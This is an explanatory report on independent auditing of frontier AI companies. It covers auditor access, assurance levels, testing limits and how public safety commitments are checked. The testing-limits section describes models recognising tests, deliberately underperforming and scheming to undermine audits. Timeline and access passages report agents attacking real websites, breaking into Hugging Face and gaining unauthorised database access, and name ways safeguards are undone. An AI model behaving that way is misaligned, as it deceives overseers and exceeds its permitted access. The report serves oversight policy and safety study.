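# Making AI audits effective: regulators, licensing, security rules and outside checks on company safety commitments

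## What an AI audit is and why it needs rules around it

An AI audit is an independent, structured check of whether an AI developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its practices meet stated criteria. It ends in a reported conclusion. Accountants do much the same for a company's financial statements, and testing laboratories for electrical goods. AI companies have faced far less of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that auditing in the full sense did not yet exist, although they counted a handful of early examples. Most outside assessors had the same access to a model as any ordinary user. (Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, which is worth remembering when they recommend more of them.)

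An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example whether it can find security holes in software or whether it deceives its users. The result is one piece of evidence for an audit, which also covers things that testing the model can't reveal, such as who inside the company can copy the model, how managers decide it is safe enough to release, and which systems the company uses only internally.

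The companies in question build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best performance on a broad set of tests. Laws tend to rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model, and sometimes also consider the developer's revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, cited estimates that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, while the compute needed to reach any given level of performance was falling. A compute threshold fixed in a statute will therefore cover more and more models that are no longer near the state of the art, and may miss a frontier model trained with less compute.

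Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so an audit that ignored the risk of theft would provide little evidence of how safe the model would be if stolen.

Developers already check their own work, and they can see everything, but they are also trying to move fast and win customers while they decide whether a product is too risky to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and they point to the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose maker did much of its own certification before two fatal crashes. Bommasani and colleagues add the oil industry, which documented the risks of climate change internally while misrepresenting them in public. Outsiders are more credible but usually see much less. There is some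 evidence that they can still find problems. Government testers in Britain and the United States identified safety problems in unreleased models, and the developers fixed them before release. A third-party audit is meant to give outsiders the access that developers have while leaving them free to report what they find.

### From claim to consequence

An audit can change what a company does only if several conditions are met, and any one of them can fail even when the others hold. The company has to make a claim that someone can check. The auditor needs access to the evidence, and the competence and independence to judge it. The report has to reach people outside the company, and somebody has to act on it.

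An auditor can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments only if the company has made some. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that outsiders could not tell whether leading developers used several known methods of protecting model weights, including systems for detecting disloyal staff. Where a company has made no commitment, an auditor has to measure it against someone else's standard, and standards for AI are still at an early stage.

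In a recent example of restricted access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems in September 2026. Critics said the programme the company announced in November offered less, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, without prior approval, its assessors must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. But assessors who never hear staff talk among themselves will often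 not know what to ask for.

An audit can fail because of poor judgement even when the auditors have good access. The auditors of Enron, the American energy trader, and Wirecard, the German payments company, approved their accounts for years before the companies collapsed. Brundage and colleagues take the two cases as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

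Published reports leave out much of the existing work on AI. Developers publish a document called a system card with each major model, but Brundage and colleagues found that these cards sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them and often omit the methods. Readers cannot ask an unnamed evaluator whether the company softened a bad result.

The best figures on what happens after an evaluation come from Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026), in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and extracted 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 described a credible hazard in an identifiable model or developer. Of those 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers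 took up 40 of the 211 findings and took binding action on only one.

The true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%, because Casper and colleagues counted a response only if the company documented it publicly and attributed it to the finding. They would have counted a company that quietly fixed the fault as having done nothing. Nobody outside the companies, including customers and regulators, can say how much lower the true rate is.

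### A package of measures

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a short paper by two dozen scientists, brought together most of the remedies now under debate. *Science* published a revised version on 20 May 2024. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI, and their co-authors included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They started from the premise that if someone built highly autonomous AI today, nobody would know how to make it safe or test whether it was, and that competing companies and countries would be tempted to cut corners.

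Their proposals correspond fairly closely to the failures described above. They asked companies for detailed "if-then" commitments, open to independent scrutiny, to produce checkable claims while legislation was pending. Each commitment would name a dangerous capability and the safety measures the company would take if it found that capability. Most large developers have since published similar commitments, usually called safety frameworks. The 2023 text also called for regulators to have access to advanced models before deployment, so that they would have evidence. The *Science* version asked for auditors to have white-box access from the start of development, meaning that they could inspect a model's weights, internals and training instead of only sending it questions. Early access matters because a company may use a model internally long before selling it, and because a problem is easier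 to fix during training than in the week before launch.

Bengio and colleagues would leave judgement to national institutions with strong technical expertise and the authority to act swiftly. Governments would also require developers to register models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, so that officials would get information even when a company preferred to withhold it. Developers and owners would be legally accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

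The strongest proposed powers were for exceptionally capable future systems, such as models that could escape human control. Governments should be prepared to license the development of these systems, pause it in response to worrying capabilities, and require information security that could withstand hackers working for a state. The *Science* version also made developers responsible for demonstrating safety through a structured argument called a safety case. The proposals aimed to spare small and predictable models, and academic research, from undue bureaucracy.

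Security supports audits less directly than the other measures do. It keeps an audit's result relevant but doesn't make the audit more accurate. An auditor's approval of a developer's safeguards is worth very little once a thief is running the same model without them.

In the *Science* version, Bengio and colleagues proposed requirements that tighten automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Suppose a legislature decides now that the first model able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided will trigger a licensing duty and stricter security requirements. If a model later shows this ability in an evaluation, the requirements take effect at once, without a new vote. If no such model appears, developers never have to meet them. Legislators who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on the rule, because they only have to settle what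 should happen in each case.

Rules that take effect automatically when a model reaches a milestone need audits at least as much as ordinary rules do. Someone has to detect that the model has reached the milestone, and the developer has a commercial reason to find that it has not. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often recognise when they are being tested, which could lead evaluators to underestimate what a model would do in real use. Test results can also be inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, although it had not shown that the model did. A law with an automatic trigger would have to specify who decides in such a case and whether doubt counts for or against applying the rule.

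### Why disclosure is not enough

A simpler policy would make companies publish more and let the public judge. Companies could disclose much more than they do. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. On average, they scored 31% for information on how they reduce risks and 15% for information on the effects of their models once in use. Bommasani and colleagues want to prioritize public disclosure in many areas, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm.

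They also regard it as insufficient without verification, and there are several reasons to agree. Some of the most important details should stay confidential. If a developer published exactly how its model might help someone make a biological weapon, or how its safeguards against that work, it would help people who want to make one. Other details are harmless to publish but hard to interpret. A test score means little unless the reader knows the test conditions, how hard the company tried to draw out the dangerous behaviour, and whether the result would carry over to real use. Judging that takes expertise that most customers and many governments lack. A company also cannot disclose faults that its own staff missed.

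Brundage and colleagues therefore propose the approach used in financial auditing, in which qualified outsiders read the confidential material and publish a conclusion that others can rely on. They also note that the public persistently expects a financial audit to guarantee the absence of fraud, while auditors undertake to do something more modest. A badly explained AI audit could mislead people in the same way, and perhaps more easily, since they have less experience of what AI failures look like.

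### The evidence dilemma

The more serious objection is that AI changes quickly and the science of testing it is immature, so rules written now may require the wrong things. The standard name for this problem is the "evidence dilemma", a term Bommasani and colleagues took from an international scientific report that Bengio led. Measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, or make some risks impossible to reduce if capabilities jump suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts more weight on the danger that governments acting in haste could entrench interventions that do not work.

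The objection has force because experts disagree. Bommasani and colleagues reported in 2025 that some specialists thought the gravest risks were decades away, while others with the same partial evidence thought society-wide harm could arise within months. The objection applies to audit methods too. Krywko reported in the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. A law that prescribed today's tests could oblige companies to keep running them after they had stopped measuring anything useful.

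Those who favour acting early point to history. American law required approval of medicines before sale only after a toxic preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States didn't require belts in all new cars until 1968, after nearly a decade of debate and resistance from carmakers. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that AI will allow so much time. They also cite the Stern Review, the British government's study of the economics of climate change, which estimated that inaction could cost 5% of world output a year, against about 1% for cutting emissions. The climate example shows that acting on forecasts can be reasonable, but it rested on much firmer measurements than anyone has for AI, so it doesn't show that AI forecasts are good enough to act on.

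*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, as a set of rules that mainly produce evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain powers to check what they say. This makes a fair amount of sense for auditing, because a right to inspect a company's records and models does not go out of date when testing methods improve, as a list of compulsory tests does. The approach is weaker where harm could occur before the evidence has accumulated, and for that case Bengio and colleagues wanted licensing powers ready in advance.

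The argument for waiting has also weakened since the California report appeared, because there is now more evidence of the risks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that risks once considered hypothetical had become documented concerns, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

### From the 2023 pledges to December 2026

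- **2023:** Leading AI companies make voluntary safety pledges to the Biden administration.
- **May 2024:** *Science* publishes the Bengio and Hinton package, and companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI safety, and requests an expert report.
- **June 2025:** The California report recommends a "trust but verify" approach.
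- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, which later inspires similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.
- **January 2026:** Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of how much confidence an audit justifies.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI's AI agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and demands for outside scrutiny grow.
- **29 September 2026:** The White House presents an executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praises working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as reported by Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.
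- **4 October 2026:** President Trump puts the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.
- **November 2026:** OpenAI names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors, and California sues the company over alleged losses of control, as covered in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
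- **3 December 2026:** The accord's signatories agree to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim for a board committee review by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
- **4 December 2026:** Three federal proposals that would let a new regulator block dangerous models are before Congress, one of them still a discussion draft, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

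## What auditors need to see, and how sure an audit can be

An auditor can judge only what the company lets it examine, so an audit's conclusion means little unless readers know what access the auditor had. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of the options. It separated black-box access (queries only), grey-box access (a partial view of the model's internals), white-box access (everything inside the model) and "outside-the-box" access (the code, data and documents around the model).

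Later writers kept these terms but defined them differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, allow black-box access to include a model's written reasoning, while Brundage and colleagues class that as grey-box. Because the label alone is ambiguous, an audit report has to list what the auditors could see and do.

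### What each kind of access adds

An auditor with only query access sends the model questions or tasks and studies the answers. One success is enough to prove that the model can do something dangerous. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit. The advantages it describes include that the results show how the system behaves in practice and that the method works whatever the system's internal design.

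It is much harder to prove that a model can't do something than to prove that it can. Auditors can't try every possible input, and Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can't guarantee the absence of a fault without further assumptions. Queries also don't show whether the model itself refused or a separate filter blocked the request. If it was the filter, the protection disappears once someone switches it off.

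Auditors can fill part of this gap with reasoning traces and versions of the model without safeguards. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. According to Charnock and colleagues, reading it can help an auditor tell a model that lacks an ability from one that is refusing or underperforming. Auditors need to read it with some caution, since Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the explanations language models give for their decisions tend not to match the process that produced them. A developer can also turn off the filters and supply a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse harmful requests. Tests on that version show how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed.

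A company may also share the probability that the model gave to each possible next word. Charnock and colleagues say this makes measurements less noisy. The probabilities can also let the recipient work out the model's size and parts of its design, which helps explain why companies hesitate to share them.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. An auditor who can do this can look for abilities the model has but doesn't normally display. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of that training. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model or someone might steal it, because an attacker could then do the same.

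Access to the weights and internals also gives an auditor a better way to search for failures. The auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use those calculations to search for an input that breaks the safeguards. Inputs found this way often look like nonsense, so a human tester would be very unlikely to try them.

The other is some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a model will answer conservatives and liberals differently. Queries only let the auditor compare sample answers, but access to the internals lets the auditor check whether the model's internal state differs at all according to the user's stated politics. If the auditor finds no difference, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to those politics.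 These techniques are still imperfect, and nobody has yet thoroughly analyzed a large model's internals.

Companies have argued against deeper access. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they concede that some query-based attacks on language models are competitive with attacks that use the model's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an auditor needs more than queries. The answer should depend on the claim being audited. Queries may be enough to refute a claim that a model is harmless, but they are a weak basis for confirming one.

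### Records, documents and staff

Some risks don't show up in a model's answers, or are much easier to find elsewhere. Two studies of widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse material, that earlier checks had overlooked. Training records can also show whether the developer took shortcuts and whether the training data included test questions, which would inflate the model's test scores.

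Compute logs are records of how a company used its computing hardware. They matter because testing one model can't reveal that the company has another. If the logs account for nearly all the hardware's time, little time is left for a large training run the auditor doesn't know about. Brundage and colleagues think this accounting is technically hard, and they expect auditors at the lower levels of assurance to take a company's figures on trust.

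Documents and interviews show how people at the company make decisions. An auditor can compare the release policy with meeting notes, decision logs and incident reports, then ask staff what happened. Managers might routinely override a sound policy before a launch, and an auditor who only tested the model wouldn't find out. Internal test results let the auditor concentrate on what the company didn't test.

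All of this takes time, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a form of access. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With longer periods, evaluators can design tests for the particular model and repeat those with doubtful results. The extra time can also protect the developer, since a rushed test may overstate a danger as well as miss one.

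The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Queries and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in capability would call for grey-box access and substantial information. They reserve white-box access and comprehensive information mainly for step changes in capability and for cases where the release decision depends on the result. This is their interpretation of the code, and regulators may not share it. Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks, though a company can reduce that risk by letting auditors run their analyses on its own servers without copying the weights.

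### Why a sound model test can mislead

Auditors can reach a wrong conclusion about a company even when their findings about what they examined are correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

The first, portfolio blindness, comes from auditing only the most visible product. A developer typically has many models, including research versions, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than anything it sells. The public learns nothing about these other models from a good result for the flagship chatbot.

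Configuration drift occurs when the system around a model changes but the model doesn't. For example, staff might connect the model to a new tool or relax a filter for some users. The risk may then be quite different, even though the weights are the same ones the auditor tested.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help with it when a user splits the task into innocent-looking pieces across several accounts. Conversely, strong outside controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

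The fourth error is to check the security of the public product alone. A company may protect that product well but its research computers poorly, so such an audit can badly underestimate the risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should mainly examine the company as a whole, including its models and systems, computing hardware and governance. An audit can still concentrate on one part if it explains how that part relates to the rest. The four errors are plausible, and the security example is close to decisive where theft is a serious possibility. There is much less evidence that anyone can audit a whole AI company well. Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture, and they say the field still needs a standard method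 for combining such different kinds of evidence into one judgement.

### When a finding should expire

Because AI systems change often, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the finding should automatically stop counting as valid until an auditor has checked again.

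Different parts of a company change at different speeds. Governance and safety culture might need a deep review once or twice a year, while a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Only automated monitoring can keep up with the fastest changes, such as adjustments to filters. Researchers have begun to build tools that query a model through its public interface and detect when its behaviour no longer matches an earlier "fingerprint".

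The word "materially" is the weak point, because there is no agreement on how much an AI system must change before an old finding lapses. Financial auditors, by contrast, have thresholds for how large an error must be before it matters. If the threshold for AI systems is too low, companies will face constant re-examination over trivial updates, but if it is too high, they can go on citing audits of systems they no longer run.

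### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit justifies. A high level doesn't mean a company is safe, since an auditor could conclude with very high assurance that its safeguards are poor. The cost figures below are the authors' estimates, which they call very uncertain, and the dates are their expectations as of January 2026.

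| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already piloted |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

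An AAL-1 audit covers one system. The auditor can query several versions of it, read its reasoning, switch off some filters and see a few internal documents. This is enough to find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. The auditor accepts most of what the company says without verifying it.

At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. It gets grey-box access to the key systems, samples of the training logs, and records of how the company allocated its computing power, and it interviews staff from several departments. It repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. This should expose sloppiness and selective reporting of good results. The auditor still has to assume that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively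 deceiving it.

At AAL-3, the audit covers everything the company does. Auditors have white-box access to all models, monitor the company continuously, and can read relevant internal communications and examine any decision. They should detect most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. The audit's conclusions still assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent.

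AAL-4 is for cases where a company or government has strong reasons to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, test samples of hardware for tampering and rely on logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. One use Brundage and colleagues have in mind is verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even then, an auditor could miss an entirely new method of evasion.

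They recommend that all frontier AI undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and that the most advanced developers soon move up to AAL-2. The two higher levels are not yet feasible, for three connected reasons. First, auditors would have to know that they had seen everything important, and even a very small act can matter a great deal, such as carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Second, the information that would best reassure outsiders is often what a company most needs to keep secret. Some tools let an auditor run a test without either side seeing the other's secrets, and Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems that no customer uses. Third, the auditors' picture would have to stay complete as the company changed, which requires monitoring that nobody has yet built at this scale.

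Brundage and colleagues suggest cheaper substitutes for some of this technology, including rewards for whistleblowers, auditors who work inside the company, and strict vetting of auditors. These could allow an early trial of AAL-3, but would be hard to extend to the whole industry.

### One claim at four levels

If a company claims that its safeguards block assistance with biological weapons, an auditor would have to establish what the claim means before testing it. The claim might cover one chatbot or every model the company runs, and "assistance" might include facts from a textbook or only help that an expert would find useful. Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

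In an AAL-1 audit, specialists might spend three weeks testing the chatbot with its safeguards on and off. The tests with safeguards off show whether the model has dangerous knowledge to offer. If it has none, a clean result with safeguards on is very little evidence that they work. The auditor could conclude that it found no way to get meaningful help from this version in the time available, but not that a more patient attacker would fail or that the same filters protect the version supplied to a large customer. It would also have only the company's word that the filters were always on.

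An AAL-2 audit could establish that the tested safeguards are the ones in use. The auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, review earlier incidents and ask the staff who handle suspicious conversations what they do with them. The auditor might also try spreading a request across several accounts. A favourable report could state that the safeguards worked as described in the areas examined and that managers followed their own release policy, but a research model outside the sample might still have no safeguards.

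At AAL-3, the finding could cover every model the company runs, including internal ones, and monitoring would alert the auditor if someone relaxed a filter. The auditor would also examine how well the company protects the weights. A company determined to deceive might still tamper with the monitoring. Only AAL-4 would give outsiders good reason to believe the company wasn't hiding a copy of the model with the safeguards removed.

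No level could rule out someone finding a new way around the safeguards. The higher levels remove doubts about whether the company is telling the whole truth, but they depend on much the same science of testing as the lower ones. The public would also have to take more on trust here than in most audits, because the test questions and answers may be too dangerous to publish.

### The limits of testing

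The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on how badly a model might behave. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluations often miss problems that exist. Standard sets of test questions may have leaked into the training data, or may measure something other than the ability they are named after. When people test a model by trying to provoke bad behaviour, the results depend heavily on their skill. Small differences in how two teams set up the same test can also change the results.

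More troublingly, a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Some models can recognise tests, as the California report noted in 2025. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would make a dangerous model look safe, and asking more questions of the same kind would not necessarily help. Auditors can look for inconsistencies between a model's answers, its written reasoning and its internals, though none of these checks is conclusive. The need for such checks is one of the better arguments for giving auditors more than query access.

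In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought there were "at least a few months" before AI systems could scheme in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Those months have passed, so auditors can no longer rely on that margin. Testing has also become riskier. During 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Evaluators now have to consider whether the test environment can contain the model.

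Some remedies are ordinary good practice. Auditors can record their methods and criteria for success before they see any results, so that neither side can adjust them afterwards. Companies can promise not to keep the test questions or train on them. Brundage and colleagues found that companies often declined to promise this, which left evaluators unsure whether their tests would still work on the next model.

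### Access in practice

Brundage and colleagues surveyed third-party assessment as it stood in December 2025, drawing on published documents and their own experience. Outsiders rarely if ever saw training data, model internals or even basic training documents. In the deepest arrangements they knew of, government institutes and the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research still worked through the company's interface. These evaluators also had access to some non-public documents, the models' written reasoning, model versions that don't refuse requests and, in one case, a staff interview. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

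Even limited access was often unreliable. Companies capped queries so tightly that some tests were impractical, updated models during an evaluation, or switched to a weaker model at busy times without telling anyone. Only a few hundred people worked full-time for specialised frontier AI evaluators, including government ones. The authors knew of no third party that had tested a Chinese frontier model before release.

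Evaluators have since begun to write down what they need. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025, published a first standard, AEF-1. It requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the subject of the evaluation, that they be free to choose their methods, and that they disclose conflicts of interest. Their payment can't depend on the result. Evaluators can cite the standard in negotiations, but Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which kind of access each evaluation needs.

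The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers third-party evaluators guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute has highlighted related advice from other members. Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and ways of defeating safeguards. France's recommends that evaluators with little time or computing power first work out which results would affect a decision.

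The companies' own position leaves them more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of leading developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate". OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that assessors can publish detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Such a review can catch mistakes and dangerous details, but it also lets the company press for softer wording before publication.

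In a 2026 letter that Jefferson Public Radio reported, more than 200 researchers and evaluators asked companies to admit several evaluation groups, give each the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full editorial control. If Sydney Von Arx's description is accurate, the four assessors OpenAI took on in November have less than that, and the limits on them would rule out an AAL-3 audit for all four and even an AAL-2 audit for two.

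Evaluators with no legal right to demand access also have to worry about being invited back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assembly member who wrote legislation on AI auditors, said evaluators had told her they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

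## How outsiders check company safety commitments

Evaluators who have no legal right to enter a company can still compare its actions with its promises. Leading AI developers have made public safety promises since 2023, first to governments and then in their own policies. Evaluators learn little from this comparison if a promise is vague or if the company can reword it once it becomes inconvenient.

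### What companies have promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the commitments, which included having people inside and outside each company try to make its models misbehave, protecting unreleased model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing what the models can and can't do. There was no penalty for breaking these promises, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them.

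The July version also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so signatories did not have to change their existing products. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

The core of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, is a safety framework that each company writes for itself. Two companies can therefore make the same commitment but disagree about which abilities are dangerous and what to do about them.

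Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, covers four kinds of dangerous capability. A model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons, or help a well-funded team design new ones. It might hold a position in which it could commit serious sabotage, or it might automate the work of large research teams. For each, Anthropic describes what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and what it thinks every developer should do. These can differ widely. On new weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, but recommends that the industry be able to withstand even attackers with ample money and staff. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

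OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version (2025) tracks three areas in which new abilities could cause severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In May 2026 OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and kept the older document as the foundation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after concluding that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

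Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties safeguards to "critical capability levels", the points at which a model without those safeguards could cause severe harm.

### Making a promise checkable

One of the 2023 commitments was that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse and harm. To judge whether 16 companies had kept it, Wang and colleagues looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to act. They found enough evidence at only two, Google and Inflection. Another scorer could reasonably have given credit to every company that employed a trust and safety team, or to none of them.

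To be checkable, a promise has to state when it applies, how the company will test, what it will do about the result, who decides, and by what date. The 2023 commitment could be rewritten along these lines:

| Part | Checkable wording | What an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The promise covers any model that beats the company's previous best on a named set of tests. | Scores for every model, including internal ones |
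| Test | The safety team has 30 days to examine the finished model, with its safeguards on and off. | Access logs and test records |
| Safeguard | Nobody may use the model, inside or outside the company, until the team has closed every finding it rated serious. | Release dates and the list of findings |
| Decision-maker | The head of the team can block a release, and only the board can overrule that decision, in writing. | Decision logs and board minutes |
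| Date | From 1 March 2027, the company publishes the outcome within 30 days of each release. | The published reports |

Under the rewritten commitment, an auditor could establish a breach by comparing two dates, without judging the company's safety culture. If staff started using a model on 4 May and the team closed its last serious finding on 11 May, the company broke its promise. Managers could still weaken the check by appointing a compliant head of safety or pressing the team to rate findings as minor.

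Precise wording also goes out of date, and Anthropic has moved away from it for that reason. According to the changelog in its policy, in October 2024 the company stopped specifying in advance which tests would decide whether a model was dangerous, because fixed tests might miss new risks or prove too strict. It now prefers to require "a strong argument" for safety rather than a list of controls, because it found such lists too rigid for future models. Outsiders can assess an argument, but competent outsiders may disagree about whether it is strong, and Anthropic accepts that developers will too.

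Safety commitments should probably be precise about procedure and leave scientific methods open to change. Tests of whether a model can help make weapons may need to change every few months, but there is much less reason to change who can stop a release or how soon the company must publish. Anthropic already separates the two to some extent. It promises to commission a review about once a year of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review won't cover whether the results were any good.

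### Scoring companies from public documents

Anyone can score a company from what it publishes, without asking permission. Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight White House commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which they applied to all 16 signatories. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363. The whole team discussed the other 117, and much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague.

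The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off at the end of 2024, while most of the others had signed at least 15 months before it. The six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, but its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right, because no company scored above 66.7%, and even if the other five had all scored that much, the average would have been about 21%.

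A zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence in what the company had published, not that the company broke its promise. They deliberately ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent but secret protection for its model weights would get the same zero as a company with none. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, though at least one company met each of the security indicators without apparent harm.

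High scores can mislead as well. The commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or images received full marks. Every company earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to the same government-run consortium, whether or not they shared anything about risks there. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two charities, even though encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems and question whether commitments this general mean much.

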